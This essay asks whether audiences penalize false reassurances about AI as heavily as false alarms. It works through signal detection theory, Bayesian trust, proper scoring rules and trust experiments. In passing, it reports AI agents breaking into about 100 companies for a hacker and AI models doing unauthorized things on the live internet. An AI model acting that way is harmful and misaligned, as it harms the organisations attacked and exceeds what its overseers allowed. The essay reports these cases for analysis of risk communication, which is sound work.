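# Whether audiences penalize false reassurance about AI as heavily as false alarms

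## What counts as a false alarm or a false reassurance about AI

A false alarm is a warning of danger or upheaval that does not come true in the time and form stated. A false reassurance is a claim that something will not happen, or is nothing to worry about, that events later contradict. Public debate about AI has produced many of both. Some people predicted the end of a profession that then went on hiring, while others said AI systems could not do something that the systems did within a few years.

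A false alarm or a false reassurance can reduce a speaker's credibility, meaning how much the speaker's next claim changes an audience's beliefs or actions. The penalty is the fall in credibility after an error. An expert who is unsure has a reason to sound calm if audiences penalize false alarms more heavily than false reassurances, and to sound worried if the reverse is true. Comparing the penalties requires identifying which statements were errors and of which kind, which takes a fair amount of work when the statements are about AI.

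### Four outcomes

The usual scheme comes from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a real signal from noise. Hanover College's teaching page *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of a British radar operator in the Second World War, who sees dots on a screen that may be enemy aircraft or noise and must decide whether to alert the nearest air base. Aircraft are either there or not, and the operator either raises the alarm or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. When the operator stays quiet, the theory calls the outcome a "miss" if aircraft are there and a "correct rejection" if they aren't. For public statements about AI, "false reassurance" and "all-clear" are plainer terms.

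| | It happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | Hit. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI models specialized for cyberattacks were months away. By October AI agents had broken into about 100 companies. | False alarm. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. In 2026 radiologists are still in demand. |
| Someone reassured | False reassurance. In 2022 a group of forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system reached that score in July 2025. | All-clear. Anyone who told a medical student in 2016 that radiology would still be a career in 2026 was right. |

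The hit is a good one on timing. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Act now*, reported the Five Eyes warning on June 23. On September 25, according to Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, a hacker set AI agents loose on more than 1,200 websites and left them to work alone. The break-ins, at the farm-equipment maker Deere among others, cost about $5,000 in model fees. On form the warning was slightly off, since the agents ran on DeepSeek models and Anthropic's Claude Code, which are general tools. Most scorers would probably let that pass. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger, fits the same picture: 27 reported AI-assisted attacks in 2024, 80 in 2025, and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. (The ledger counts published reports, though, and reporters look harder once a subject is in the news.)

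Hinton's forecast counts as an alarm because it predicted upheaval in a profession, even though nobody was in danger. He reasoned that algorithms would soon read medical images better than doctors (Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*). Demand for radiologists has instead risen by 26% in the ten years since (Dans, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*).

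The Olympiad forecast is harder to classify as false reassurance. It came from superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction, and Williams (2026) cites it in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* as evidence that critics have underrated AI. But a forecast of 2.3% does not rule out the event, and the forecasters were judging a mathematics contest, not telling anyone they were safe.

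All four cells matter when judging a source. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* gives the example of a memory test in which participant A correctly recognizes 70% of the old items and wrongly calls 5% of the new items old, while participant B's rates are 75% and 24%. B recognizes more old items simply by saying "old" more readily. Similarly, a commentator could avoid missing any disaster by warning about everything, or avoid all false alarms by dismissing everything.

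A weakness of this definition is that it puts warnings that prevented harm because people heeded them in the same category as baseless warnings, since the outcome alone cannot distinguish the two.

### Capability and danger

"Language models cannot reason" is a claim about what the models can do, not about safety. A listener turns it into reassurance by inferring that models that cannot reason cannot plan an attack or take over an office job, that they therefore cannot do much harm, and that there is nothing to prepare for. The speaker may have meant only the original claim.

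Listeners probably take doubts about AI's capability as reassurance about its dangers because the best-known warnings start from high capability. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes worried researchers as believing that AI "could get so good it could be bad", so someone who denies the "so good" appears to have ruled out the "bad" as well. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to widespread disappointment, The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* described critics who thought the technology important but unlikely to transform people's lives drastically. That view is a forecast about the coming years, and it was prompted by a product that, according to Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, "seemed to be just fine."

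Inferring that AI is safe because it is weak can be a mistake, since weak software can do harm too. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. A hospital manager who accepts that argument would take "language models cannot reason" as a warning.

Hinton's radiology forecast made the same kind of error in the opposite direction. Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, blames the error on ignorance of what radiologists do, which includes much more than interpreting images. According to Dans, nearly all radiologists now use AI daily. So Hinton's prediction about the software held up better than his prediction about jobs, and his mistake was mostly in inferring the second from the first.

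Researchers can study the danger from AI without predicting what it will be able to do. Cantrill points to a RAND report on extinction risk whose researchers consulted 11 in-house experts, including six on biotechnology and two on nuclear weapons, and deliberately left out AI experts. To avoid forecasting AI's capabilities, they asked which capabilities it would need to cause each catastrophe. Someone could accept every finding and still have no view on whether AI will gain those capabilities by 2030, or ever. Claims about danger and claims about capability therefore need separate scores.

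### Camps that cross

A warner says AI is, or soon will be, dangerous. A capability skeptic says AI systems cannot do a particular thing, or will soon stop improving. A risk skeptic says AI poses little danger, whatever it can do. Some prominent figures don't fit the division people often assume, with warners on one side and both types of skeptic on the other.

The clearest case is Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, who in about six weeks offered the public a reassurance about AI and drew a charge of alarmism, without any obvious change of view. Marcus had called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", which is capability skepticism. In September 2026, AI company staff were saying publicly that AI might kill everyone. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about that scenario, while granting that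 superintelligent machines would presumably exist someday. The same post warned of harms already under way. Within a month Marcus was predicting that AI would cost lives and calling for more regulation, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Marcus (2026), in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, then listed phishing, deepfake pornography, disinformation and surveillance among the damage. By late October Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, was using a Marcus post about AI agents and American banks as a case study in fear-raising.

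Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, takes almost the opposite position. *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火* (董), a Chinese account of a September 2026 interview, reports that he expects the world's need for computing to grow perhaps a billionfold as AI agents multiply, so he hardly doubts AI's capability. But *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that he also told CBS there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would bring the end of the world. This reassurance is limited, since he called safety concerns legitimate and wanted companies to put more engineering effort into them.

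Williams defends a position between these, "responsible" skepticism, which accepts that AI is progressing quickly and doubts only that it will remake the world within a few years. Williams says that none of the arguments for this doubt is conclusive. Someone who holds this view has not denied AI's capabilities, so events cannot refute them on that point, and has not told anyone to relax.

### Warnings and sales talk

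An overclaim is a failed promise of progress or benefit, usually from someone selling AI. A company that promises a major advance and ships a modest upgrade has overclaimed. It has neither warned of danger nor denied it, so its error belongs in neither of the table's error cells.

Audiences mix overclaims about AI with warnings about it, partly because some of the people who give the warnings also sell AI. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have called for more caution. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that those loudest about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Marcus goes further and argues that talk of extinction brings in investment. Huang suspects "ulterior reasons" for the warnings. Listeners who see warnings as a type of advertising then treat broken product promises as failed warnings.

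A single statement can also be both a false alarm and a false reassurance. In 2016, Hinton, who then worked for Google, combined a claim that would have suited a sales brochure, "algorithms will soon read scans better than doctors", with an alarm, "stop training radiologists".

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that the AI industry's record of wrong predictions is a reason to distrust what its people say about catastrophe. The argument has some merit, because a habit of overestimating how fast AI will improve counts against a warning that depends on fast improvement. But that habit is much weaker evidence about what very capable systems would do if somebody built them, and a disappointing product launch is almost irrelevant to that question.

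### When errors come due

A flat denial of capability can fail in a day. "AI cannot do this" needs one counterexample, and the Olympiad result was a counterexample with a date on it. (Some denials are vaguer, and a skeptic can always reply that the machine did not really reason.)

A warning that gives a date can be shown to be wrong once that date passes. Cantrill says the radiology prediction, which he gives as radiology ceasing to exist by 2021, is old enough to be "unequivocally wrong". His version is much stronger than the words Jones quotes, so the wording of a failed forecast can become stronger as critics repeat it. A dated warning can also start to come true early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, describes a small conference in mid-October 2026 where many people predicted that AI would make the internet a severely hostile place within six to twelve months. About a week later,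 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, were rushing out fixes for critical flaws that researchers had found with AI. Nobody can call the conference's prediction a false alarm until the twelve months end in autumn 2027.

A warning with no date is hard to count as a false alarm because no point arrives at which it has failed. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20% over the coming decades, but *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on an interview with the Guardian, reports that he denies making a prediction at all. He uses the number to convey that the risk is serious, just as a person would refuse to board a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Hinton has also called such estimates a "wild guess". Humanity's survival would not prove him wrong, since his own figures make it the more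 likely outcome. If AI does wipe out humanity, there may be no audience left to credit his warning.

Reassurances can also be phrased so that they never fail. Johnson (2026) reported on September 17, in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, that cybersecurity experts thought established controls could largely contain the threat from AI agents. The attack on 1,200 websites began eight days later. The attack did not clearly make the reassurance false, because the experts had said that people could manage the danger, and they can still say that the victims didn't. In *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane* (Lake, 2026), the consultant Joseph Steinberg says something similar about AI models that do unauthorized things on the live internet. He says developers could easily avoid many such incidents and should do all their testing on machines cut off from the internet.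 A count of failed claims will include many blunt denials and alarms with specific dates, but will undercount less definite statements on both sides.

### Who withdraws trust, and when

Warnings and reassurances about AI reach at least six audiences, whose trust need not rise and fall together. The general public mostly sees these claims in headlines. Paying followers have chosen a point of view and paid for it. Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, offers a newsletter hostile to the AI industry for $70 a year, and its subscribers may forgive a wrong call that a stranger would not. May, in *why smart people make weak arguments*, argues that critics of AI earn attention and status by telling people what they want to hear, and people with a following who warn about AI presumably have some of the same incentive.

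Researchers can test capability claims themselves. Journalists decide whom to quote. In 2026, a year after the GPT-5 verdict, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* still introduced Marcus as "highly respected". Officials decide whom to invite, and funders decide whom to pay. Marcus thinks the people warning of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, regardless of what the public thinks of them.

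Any of these audiences can penalize a speaker for a failed claim only if it notices the failure and then trusts the speaker less. Hinton's radiology forecast failed, and critics were still bringing it up ten years later. Whether it reduced trust in him depends on the audience. Cantrill treats the forecast as a reason to discount what Hinton says about extinction, while Dans accepts that Hinton could be wrong about radiologists and right about AI. On September 16, 2026, Hinton addressed a briefing for senators at the US Capitol, led by Bernie Sanders, so the failed forecast did not stop at least some officials from hearing him.

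Most failed claims get less attention than that one. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast failed just as clearly, but few people outside forecasting circles would have known. When a skeptic or a warner keeps an audience after a mistake, it may often be because the audience never heard about the mistake, not because it forgave it.

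## How much credibility each kind of error should cost

Probability theory gives a benchmark for how much credibility a speaker should lose when a claim proves wrong, whether or not real audiences follow it. By that benchmark, neither false alarms nor false reassurances always deserve the heavier penalty. The fair penalty for each depends largely on the speaker's warning threshold, which is how probable a danger has to be before the speaker warns about it.

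### Trust as a probability

Suppose a listener thinks a commentator is either a good source, who can tell dangerous cases from safe ones fairly well, or a poor source, who guesses and is right half the time. Trust is the probability the listener gives to the commentator being a good source. In the formal model of *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), the listener applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, to a mixture of the two types weighted by trust. Evidence then changes both the listener's view of the matter and their trust in the source.

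Once the outcome is known, the rule for an error is short:

new odds that the source is good = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a good source would make the error, divided by the probability that a poor source would. For a false alarm, this is the good source's false alarm rate (the share of safe cases in which it warns) divided by the poor source's. For a false reassurance, or miss, it is the good source's miss rate (the share of dangerous cases in which it reassures) divided by the poor source's. The ratio doesn't depend on how much harm followed the error. If two dangers were equally hard to see, a miss that killed thousands and a miss that only embarrassed someone are equally good evidence about the source's ability.

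Suppose an ordinary good source catches 90% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 20% of safe cases, while a bad source makes each kind of error half the time. A listener who starts with trust of 0.5 has odds of 1 that the source is good. A false alarm multiplies those odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and trust falls to 0.29. A miss multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and trust falls to 0.17.

The fall in trust makes the listener give less weight to the source's next claim. Suppose the listener puts the probability of some new danger at 10% and then hears the source warn of it. With trust of 0.5, the warning raises that estimate to 18%. The same warning would raise it only to 14% after one earlier false alarm, and to 12% after one earlier miss.

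### Three good sources

The ordinary source loses more trust for a miss than for a false alarm, but that depends on its particular error rates. The table adds a cautious source, which warns on slight evidence, and a reluctant one, which warns only on strong evidence. Trust starts at 0.5 in every case, and the poor source still decides by coin toss.

| Good source | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Trust after a false alarm | Trust after a miss |
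|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Cautious | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Reluctant | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Even when it is working well, the cautious source raises false alarms in 40% of safe cases, so one more is weak evidence that it is guessing at random. It misses only 5% of dangers, so a miss is much stronger evidence. The reverse is true of the reluctant source, which misses 40% of dangers and raises false alarms in 5% of safe cases.

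The cautious and reluctant sources are equally able, though. Signal detection theory separates ability from threshold, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*. Ability is the distance between the average strength of the evidence in dangerous cases and in safe ones, and the threshold is the strength at which the observer says "danger". If the evidence in both kinds of case follows bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, that distance is about 1.9 standard deviations for both sources and 2.1 for the ordinary source. A listener who lowers their trust in the cautious and reluctant sources equally after a false alarm is punishing one of them for its threshold.

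As in the memory test, one error rate isn't enough to distinguish a source's ability from its threshold for raising an alarm. If its misses rise while its false alarms fall, it has probably become more reluctant to warn. If both rise, it has probably become worse at telling real risks from false ones.

The cautious source can keep some credibility even after several false alarms. Each one multiplies its odds by 0.8, so five in a row multiply them by 0.33 and leave trust at about 0.25, compared with about 0.01 for the ordinary source. A single miss would lower trust in the cautious source more than those five false alarms. One hit multiplies its odds by 1.9, which nearly makes up for three false alarms, but it takes four hits to make up for one miss.

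The audience often doesn't know a speaker's threshold. Suppose it thinks a good source is equally likely to be the cautious type or the reluctant type. Then a first error of either kind lowers trust to 0.31, but it is also evidence about the threshold. After a false alarm, the source is 89% likely to be the cautious type if it is good. The first false alarm multiplied the odds that the source is good by 0.45. A second would multiply them by only 0.72, while a miss would multiply them by 0.18. Equal penalties therefore assume a speaker whose threshold is in the middle or wholly unknown, which is probably the wrong assumption about most people with a long public record on AI.

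The fair penalty also depends on what kind of poor source the listener suspects. People suspect warners of predicting doom whatever the evidence, and industry figures of offering reassurance whatever the evidence. Few suspect either of guessing at random. Suppose the poor source warns 90% of the time regardless of the facts. A false alarm then lowers the listener's trust from 0.5 to 0.18, while a miss leaves it at 0.5, because the good and poor sources both miss 10% of dangers. Now suppose the poor source reassures 90% of the time. A miss lowers trust to 0.10, but a false alarm raises it to 0.67, because the poor source would probably not have warned. By this reckoning, a seller of AI chips who raised a false alarm about AI should gain credibility.

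### When to warn

A source can be good at spotting danger and still warn its audience too often or too rarely. The best threshold for warning depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If p is the probability of danger, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss, then warning does (1 − p) × F harm on average, and staying quiet does p × M. Warning therefore does less harm on average whenever p is above F / (F + M).

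*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version of this threshold for software that sorts cases into classes. In one example, a bank refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate. It can be right to act as if the less probable thing were true if the other mistake is harmful enough.

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for warning is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. A well-calibrated warner's 1% dangers happen 1% of the time, so 99 of every 100 warnings they give at exactly that threshold will be false alarms, even though all 100 were justified.

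*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the same reasoning to Aesop's fable. Answering a cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour, whether or not there is a wolf. The three sheep they could save are worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his cries could be false. In the fable, the villagers stopped responding when about 67% of his cries had been false.

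The 90% is an upper limit, because a boy with a 10% threshold also cries wolf when he is 50% or 95% sure. If his probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only 45% of his cries would be false. So we can't infer the threshold from a high share of false warnings alone.

The share also depends on how rare the danger is. If one case in 100 is dangerous, about 98% of the cautious source's warnings will be false, as will about 89% of the reluctant source's and 99% of the coin tosser's. The coin tosser's reassurances will be correct 99% of the time, as will those of someone who never warns about anything. Almost anyone who warns about rare dangers will therefore be wrong roughly nine times out of ten or more, and a long list of correct reassurances is weak evidence of skill.

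The best threshold for issuing a warning is higher when the danger is rarer and lower when a miss is more harmful. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a formula for the ideal threshold that adds the effects of how common the danger is and what each outcome is worth. The two effects cancel exactly when one case in 100 is dangerous and a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ideal source then misses dangers at the same rate as it raises false alarms in safe cases, and the two errors deserve equal penalties. If a miss is more harmful than that, the ideal source warns more readily and misses should hurt its credibility more, whereas false alarms should hurt it more if the danger is rarer. Two people who disagree about how likely or how bad an AI catastrophe would be may therefore reasonably disagree about how to treat the same failed warning.

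A source can also be informative without being worth following. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) models someone who receives a signal and then decides whether to pay for protection against a possible loss. Extra false alarms reduce the signal's value in proportion to the cost of protection and the frequency of safe cases. Extra misses reduce it in proportion to the frequency of dangerous cases and the loss minus the cost of protection. If one case in 100 is dangerous and a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the cautious and reluctant sources are equally valuable, each cutting the person's expected costs by about 54%. But if a miss becomes ten times as costly, the reluctant source is worth nothing, because its reassurances are too unreliable to justify skipping protection. The cautious source still cuts expected costs by about 10%.

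The main weakness of the low threshold is that it depends on people acting on warnings. Roulston and Smith also worked out what happens if people comply less as false alarms increase. In the simplest version of their model, the best threshold for a danger that is very cheap to guard against jumps from near zero to about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather.

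This is an argument for penalizing false alarms, since each one can waste attention that other warnings need. The argument is weaker than it could be because raising the threshold for a warning doesn't always help much. Roulston and Smith calculate that the saving is below 5% when confident forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms. Warnings about AI catastrophe seem closer to that case than to a forecast of tomorrow's wind, because few people who give them claim to be nearly certain. Roulston and Smith would rather have forecasters state a probability and let listeners decide what to do, so that forecasters needn't guess the audience's costs or tolerance for false alarms.

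### Scoring a percentage

When a speaker does state a probability, listeners can score it directly without guessing at a threshold. The logarithmic score looks up the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened and takes its logarithm. The usual form, according to *Scoring Rules*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, is the negative logarithm, which reads as a cost. With natural logarithms:

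- A forecast of 2% for something that then happens costs 3.91.
- A forecast of 10% for a danger that doesn't happen costs 0.11, because it gave 90% to what did happen.
- A forecast of 90% for a dated event that fails to arrive costs 2.30.

The score penalizes misplaced confidence in the same way for warnings and reassurances. The 90% alarm and the 2% reassurance were both confident and wrong. The 10% warning was barely wrong, although a critic might well list it as a false alarm. A forecaster would have to give a 10% chance to about 37 separate dangers, none of which happened, to receive the same total penalty as for the one failed 2% forecast. If each danger really had a 10% chance, the probability of none of the 37 happening would be about 2%, so the two records are equally surprising.

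This is the same benchmark as before in another form. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. The Olympiad forecast is a convenient example. The superforecasters' 2.3% cost them 3.77. Domain experts in the same forecasting tournament gave the gold-medal score 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and that cost 2.45. The result was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' forecast. A listener who had trusted the two groups equally should have moved to about 0.79 for the experts and 0.21 for the superforecasters, on this one question. (Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about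 equally accurate.)

The score is also "strictly proper", which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks a danger has a 10% chance but says 2% to sound level-headed raises their expected penalty from 0.33 to 0.41.

The logarithmic score's drawback is its severity at the extremes. If an event forecast at 0% happens, the penalty is infinite, so Huang's "0% chance" risked an infinite penalty. Gneiting and Raftery call the penalty for low-probability events harsh and note that a few extreme cases can dominate the result. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, is gentler. In its simplest form, the penalty is 0.96 for the failed 2% forecast, 0.81 for the failed 90% forecast and 0.01 for the 10% warning, and it never exceeds 1. Both scores are in use. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*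 (2025) lists the forecasting site Metaculus under the logarithmic score and Good Judgment Open under the Brier score.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores depends on whose decisions matter. Gneiting and Raftery describe proper scores for yes-or-no events as different ways of weighting the probability thresholds at which people act. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. The logarithmic score probably fits better for dangers where people ought to act at around 1%. Neither score includes the size of the harm, so both penalize a 2% forecast about a mathematics contest as much as a 2% forecast about a pandemic. The harm already affects when to warn, and counting it again in the score would punish the speaker twice.

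### One danger, many warnings

This arithmetic multiplies the evidence from separate cases, but warnings about AI often aren't separate. A researcher who says every year from 2020 to 2026 that AI could cause a catastrophe before 2040 has made one forecast seven times. That forecast isn't a false alarm yet, though the quiet years are weak evidence against it. If it implied a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, the probability of seven quiet years was 87%, compared with 100% if there was no danger. A listener who began evenly divided between the two views should now give the warner's view a probability of about 0.46.

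The same problem arises when one expert warns of many things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who gave a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk if business goes on as usual. A catastrophe means over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. Suppose the true chance was 10% in each of the 18 areas. If the areas were independent, there would be only a 15% chance of five years without a catastrophe, and the experts' penalty for that outcome would be 1.90 on the logarithmic score. If catastrophes in all 18 areas could only happen together, the warnings would amount to a single 10% forecast, and the penalty would be 0.11. The truth is surely in between, since cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, for instance, would both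 come from more capable models. And if governments and companies take serious precautions, five years without a catastrophe won't test the forecast, because it assumes business as usual.

Several false alarms can also come from one mistake. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, who tested a formal model of how people revise their view of a source, distinguish independent sources from partly dependent ones, such as sources with a common background. If five commentators relied on the same mistaken forecast of AI progress, the listener has seen closer to one false alarm than five. For the cautious type of source, one false alarm leaves trust at 0.44, while five leave it at 0.25.

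Listeners could try to judge a source before the outcome is known by comparing its claims with what they already believe. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) examines a model of this in which trust is the expected chance that a source is right. Suppose two listeners both start with trust of 0.67 and hear the same warning. The one who had put the danger at 10% raises that estimate to 18%, but their trust in the source falls to 0.55. The one who had put the danger at 90% moves to 95%, and their trust rises to 0.74. The two now disagree about the source as well as the danger, even though the outcome is still unknown.

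Von Sydow and colleagues simulated groups of 50 agents who talked to one another and updated in this way. Some groups split into lasting camps with opposite beliefs, and each camp treated contrary reports as support for its own view. In earlier simulations of isolated agents, those who revised their trust generally did no better than those who didn't, although accurate prior knowledge gave them some advantage. Listeners should therefore mostly leave their trust unchanged while a danger remains unresolved.

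Outcomes can also mislead when people heed a warning. Suppose one case in five is dangerous and precautions always work. The cautious source then gives a warning followed by no harm in 51% of cases, compared with 50% for the coin tosser. The listener learns almost nothing from this outcome, so trust should stay at about 0.5.

Warnings followed by near misses also deserve some credit. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked why people are underprepared for known hazards such as hurricanes. Their abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), defines a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster and by luck did not. People who see such an event only as a disaster that didn't occur underestimate the danger next time. Suppose, for illustration, that a near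 miss is three times as likely to follow a good source's false alarm as a coin tosser's. The likelihood ratio for the cautious source then rises from 0.8 to 2.4, and trust should go up to 0.71, even though a simple tally would count the warning as an error. Because a warner will always be tempted to call a false alarm a near miss, the credit should depend on evidence that luck prevented the harm, such as an attack that failed only because the attacker mistyped an address.

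The Forecasting Research Institute found only near-zero correlations between people's accuracy on its short-run questions and their views about long-run threats to humanity. A bad forecast about a 2025 mathematics contest should somewhat reduce a forecaster's credibility on AI progress, but on this evidence it should reduce their credibility on extinction much less.

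## How people judge a source after a single error

The most direct evidence on how people judge false reassurances and false alarms comes from an experiment about an imaginary nuclear power station. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) asked people how various incidents at the plant would change their trust in its managers. False reassurances lowered trust, most of all when the managers hid them, while a false alarm that the managers admitted to raised trust.

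### Eight incidents at a nuclear plant

The experiment grew out of an older finding that trust is easier to lose than to gain. Paul Slovic and colleagues had shown people 45 statements about how a nuclear plant was run, some good news and some bad. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07. Eiser and White thought different kinds of mistake might have quite different effects.

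The study used eight written incidents, two each for a hit, a miss, a false alarm and an all-clear. In one version of each, the managers were open with the public, and in the other they weren't. In the open false alarm, they shut down the plant and warned residents because of a warning system that turned out to be faulty. In the concealed one, they evacuated staff over a suspected fire but told nobody outside. In the open miss, they admitted in a press statement that they had wrongly ignored corrosion in a storage tank, which then released toxic material.

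Each participant judged all eight incidents, and the test statistics imply 64 participants. Eiser and White predicted that trust would be higher after correct decisions than wrong ones, after cautious decisions than incautious ones, and after openness than concealment.

| Comparison | Mean change in trust | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious decisions (hits and false alarms) against incautious ones (all-clears and misses) | +0.37 against about −0.95 | Yes |
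| Open against concealed | +0.22 against −0.80 | Yes |
| Correct against incorrect | −0.19 against −0.39 | No |

(The working paper gives −1.96 for incautious decisions, which is almost certainly a misprint. The other two comparisons both imply an overall average of −0.29, and the incautious mean has to be about −0.95 to match it.)

Whether the managers were right made little difference to trust, mainly because of the false alarms. The open false alarm raised trust more than the open hit did. The concealed false alarm left trust roughly unchanged, whereas the other three concealed incidents lowered it. The concealed miss lowered trust by far the most, and the open miss lowered it much less, even though it involved a toxic release. White and Eiser (2006) call the gain from an open false alarm the "False Alarm Effect" in their journal article on this research, *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*.

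Trusting a source more after a false alarm can be reasonable if people suspect it of offering reassurance whatever the evidence. They could well suspect nuclear managers of this, since shutdowns cost money. But a correct alarm should then raise trust much further than a false one, to 0.90 rather than 0.67 on the figures used earlier for such a source, and the participants departed from that benchmark. Perhaps they held the managers partly responsible for the real emergency.

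The experiment's main weakness is that it used only one incident for each combination, so details of wording could matter a lot. Ignoring corrosion is negligence rather than an honest misreading of ambiguous evidence, and it led to a toxic release, while the false alarms harmed nobody. Participants may therefore have penalized the misses partly for the carelessness or the harm itself. Eiser and White also tested only single incidents, and they expected people to react less favorably to several false alarms in a row.

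### Beyond the nuclear plant

Eiser and White say they found the same basic pattern for travel vaccinations, computer viruses and the licensing of new drugs. They explain it by describing the public as "intuitive detection theorists", who judge those managing a danger on how well they tell safe situations from dangerous ones, how readily they assume danger when unsure, and how open they are with the public.

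White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, tested this model on three experiments and four surveys by two research teams. All three judgments mattered, and together they explained 43% of the variation in trust on average. That is a fairly strong result, but the surveys can't establish whether the judgments influence trust or the reverse, since someone who already trusts a manager will probably also rate that manager as open and competent.

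White and Johnson found only weak and contradictory signs that the three judgments affect one another. If we add up the three separate effects in the nuclear experiment, the open false alarm should raise trust by about 0.78 and the concealed miss should lower it by about 1.56. The gain from an admitted false alarm therefore needs no special explanation, since the managers got credit for caution and openness and lost very little for being wrong. But the same sum puts the open hit at 0.98, above the open false alarm, so the finding that a false alarm can raise trust more than a hit is less reliable.

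The preference for caution also depends on the consequences of the cautious action. White, Cohrs and Göritz (2007), in *The police officer's terrorist dilemma*, gave 1,153 people scenarios in which a police officer had to decide whether to shoot a possible suicide attacker. A false alarm here means shooting an unarmed person. In this study, correct decisions did raise trust. Deciding to shoot also raised trust, but the effect varied with how much harm followed.

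People also disagreed about which error to forgive. Those who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, which the researchers used as a measure of wanting a tough stance on terrorism, reported positive trust even after police wrongly shot an unarmed suspect. Those who scored low didn't lose trust when police failed to prevent a minor attack. So an average penalty across a whole population can hide two groups with nearly opposite reactions.

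Openness seems to affect trust more when it is missing. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses about how managers communicate risks at work and found that a lack of communication reduced trust by more than open communication increased it. The nuclear averages show the same pattern, as openness raised trust slightly and concealment lowered it by almost four times as much.

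### Why a warning can sound competent

People who warn of a danger may seem more competent even before anyone knows whether they are right. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015), participants read pairs of near-identical texts by two authors, on subjects such as trekking in the Amazon or installing a computer program. One author mentioned a danger, such as leeches or damage to the hard disk, and the other had a neutral sentence in its place. When asked which author was more competent, 73% chose the one who mentioned leeches and 22% chose the other. For the computer program, the split was 69% to 26%.

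In a third text, about cooking wildebeest, 62 people chose the author who included the warning and 45 chose the other. Boyer and Parren count this as clearly above chance, but they define chance as one in three because "don't know" was an option. Hardly anyone chose it, and compared with an even split between the two authors, the result could plausibly be luck.

In a second study, the other author said something negative but harmless, for instance that the program took a long time to learn. People still preferred the author who had warned of a danger, and by similar margins, so a preference for negative remarks alone doesn't explain the effect. They generally found the author who gave the warning less pleasant, though, and mostly didn't see either author as clearly more honest.

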